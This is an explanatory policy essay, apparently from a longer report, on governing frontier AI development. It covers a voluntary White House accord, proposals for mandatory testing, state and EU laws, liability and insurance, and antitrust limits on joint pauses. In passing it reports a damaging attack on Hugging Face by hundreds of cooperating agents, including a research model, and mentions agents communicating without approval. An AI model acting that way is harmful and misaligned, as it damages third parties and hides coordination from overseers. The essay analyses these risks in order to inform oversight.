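On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

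Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so at first the auditors may have little to check except the companies' own rules.

The Accord doesn't require any company to delay a model, cap its computing power or wait before using a new model internally. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan's racing model implies that the Accord will lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down. The Accord could still affect when developers deploy agents internally if the January standards require working monitoring first, as OpenAI now does for some of its own models.

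### Laws on testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for the US government to regulate advanced models more like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

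If tests were mandatory, developers couldn't get ahead by skipping them. They could still race to submit a model first, but they would gain nothing if it failed. The June proposal applied this power only to deployment, and the November extension added training and internal use. That addition matters because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so a rule limited to deployment wouldn't have covered it.

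Company leaders broadly support third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Trump administration publicly opposes anything like "an FDA for AI", but it improvised restrictions on particular models twice that summer. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

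Laws already in place require much less:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for developers of advanced models | Test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
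| Must the government approve a release? | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |
| Internal use | Largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market | The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | Similar to California's |
| Agents | Stricter rules if the use is high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring | Only as part of a catastrophic risk | Only as part of a catastrophic risk |

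California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require developers to disclose more to outsiders. A developer in California has to follow its own framework but can rewrite it if it publishes its reasons, so the law has the same weakness as the voluntary policies whose requirements developers kept changing. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that might gain billions by releasing first.

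The EU's high-risk rules are closer to the basic governance an agent needs, since they require logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. They apply to a hiring system however many agents it contains, but they wouldn't apply to the furniture maker's purchasing agent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the rules until as late as December 2027.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law. The Compact has no agreed text yet, so nobody can say whether it would delay a release. Disclosure and independent checks could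 make compliance with a later agreement easier to verify.

### Making someone pay for failures

Liability raises the cost of a failure to the firm without anyone having to decide when a system is ready. In the refund game, an early release does 500 worth of harm to bystanders who can't sue. If courts made the firm pay 4% of that, its expected loss would rise from 15 to 35. It gains only 30 by moving early, so it would wait.

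Liability can discourage careless refund agents much more effectively than it can discourage a race towards a catastrophe. Suppose the expected harm of 500 comes from a 1% chance of doing 50,000 worth of harm, and the firm has only 1,000 in assets. The firm can't lose more than 1,000 however much the court awards, so liability adds only 10 to its expected loss. That brings the total to 25, and the firm still releases early.

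It also matters who pays for losses that agents cause. A deploying organisation can limit an agent's permissions and test it with its other agents, while only the developer can retrain the model. If an agent from one supplier misreads an invoice and an agent from another pays it, each supplier can blame the other. Making the deploying organisation liable for losses caused by the whole group of agents gives it a reason to test them together before letting them handle real money. If developers share the cost, they also have a reason to fix faults that customers can't see.

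Few laws deal specifically with agents yet, and courts mostly apply older rules about negligence, contracts and defective products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave false information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from using the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

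An EU directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. People can claim for injury or damage to private property without proving the maker was negligent, but they must show the product was defective. The directive doesn't cover a business's financial losses. If the furniture maker's agent overpays a supplier, the company's contract with the developer will largely determine who bears the loss, and software contracts usually limit the developer's liability.

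Amodei wants new laws to leave existing liability intact, so that a company couldn't escape a lawsuit by showing it had passed the required tests. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

Insurance can strengthen these incentives or remove them. If every firm pays the same premium, a firm with no monitoring passes the cost of its failures to the insurer and gains even more from releasing early. If the insurer charges an extra 40 until the monitoring works, waiting becomes the better choice again. Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, instead audits agents against a standard and insures those that pass. Such an insurer could require tests of a multi-agent system as a whole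 before covering it, but it would first need reliable data on how often these systems fail.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell their products.

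*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers several versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal agreement that every company will pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

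Firm commitments, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also make it easier to prove in court that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Companies that lose a private antitrust case pay three times the damages, and in criminal cases executives can go to prison.

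On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the essay and the other leaders' replies amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' letter. Huamani reports that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

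Publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing on a schedule, so the case looks fairly weak unless the plaintiffs find stronger evidence in private messages. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about further conversations.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks between AI companies, but Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Both can be right, because sharing research on how to monitor agents is much less legally risky than agreeing to limit training. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

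Regulators could issue guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider acceptable, with less danger of protecting ordinary collusion. But the guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it might not have prevented the September lawsuit. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can give companies an antitrust defence when they cooperate under government supervision. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also solve the enforcement problem that Karpf raises, but Congress would have to pass it.

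### Objections and replies

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing frontier development protects the companies already leading it. This is a fair worry if the rules freeze companies' current positions or require tests that only rich companies can afford. California's law reduces the second problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Capability thresholds should also restrict the leaders first, which gives smaller companies time to catch up. The danger of protecting the leaders is greater if they help decide what counts as passing the tests.

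In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the most common objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by restricting chip exports, and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is convincing for a delay of weeks, but much less so for the extra "year or two" that he says could greatly reduce the risk, because the best Chinese models are only months behind. A slowdown that long would probably need either China's cooperation or much more effective export controls.

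Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a similar problem because no developer can withdraw them after release. In a post reproduced by The Code, Amodei argues that rules can leave room for these models while addressing their particular risks, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. Testing before release could work for developers that a government can regulate, but it can't stop people from downloading a model released elsewhere.

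Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, getting there a year later would mean about 600,000 more deaths. Cutting the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by 0.01 percentage points would save more lives than that on average. But if AI could prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut that chance by almost 0.4 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. People who think the risk is negligible, or that extra time wouldn't reduce it, therefore have good reason to oppose slowing down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replies that the slowdown supporters want is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Such a slowdown would delay the benefits less, but it would also leave less time for safety work.

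Companies might also promise to slow down and then cheat. Embedded evaluators could catch a developer that secretly trained a model if they could see all of its computing power and report what they found. Checking a government that doesn't want inspectors would be much harder. There is also some reason to doubt the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, points out that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. However, a company could oppose rules that would cost it money and still sincerely want its rivals to slow down.

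### Which proposals would affect groups of agents

Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of cooperating agents as one of two reasons for pacing. But most of the proposals concern how capable a model may become or what tests it must pass, and none sets a standard that individual agents must meet before an operator connects them.

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | What it applies to |
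|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing directly, since it asks for tools to use later | Model development |
| Capability thresholds, and tests with power to block | The prize for being first | Models |
| A wait before new models help build their successors | The prize for being first | Developers' internal research agents, alone or in groups |
| Embedded evaluators | What others can see | Developers' models and practices |
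| White House Accord | What others can see | Developers' internal controls |
| California and New York laws | What others can see | Models, including some internal use |
| EU high-risk rules | The cost of a failure, through fines | Agents in certain uses, alone or in groups |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Liability and insurance | The cost of a failure | Almost any agent or group |

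Of these measures, the proposed wait before developers use AI for AI research comes closest to controlling when they deploy groups of agents, because automated research is likely to involve many agents at once. But the wait would end after a fixed time, even if no one had tested the agents as a group. Embedded evaluators could also look for unapproved communication between agents, if they had access to running systems as well as finished models.

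Most of these measures would have little effect on the furniture maker. Slowing frontier development might delay the next model, but the company could still connect its purchasing, checking and payment agents tomorrow using models already on sale. Only liability and insurance would directly affect whether it did so, and only if the company expected to pay for any harm the agents caused or an insurer asked how the three agents performed together.
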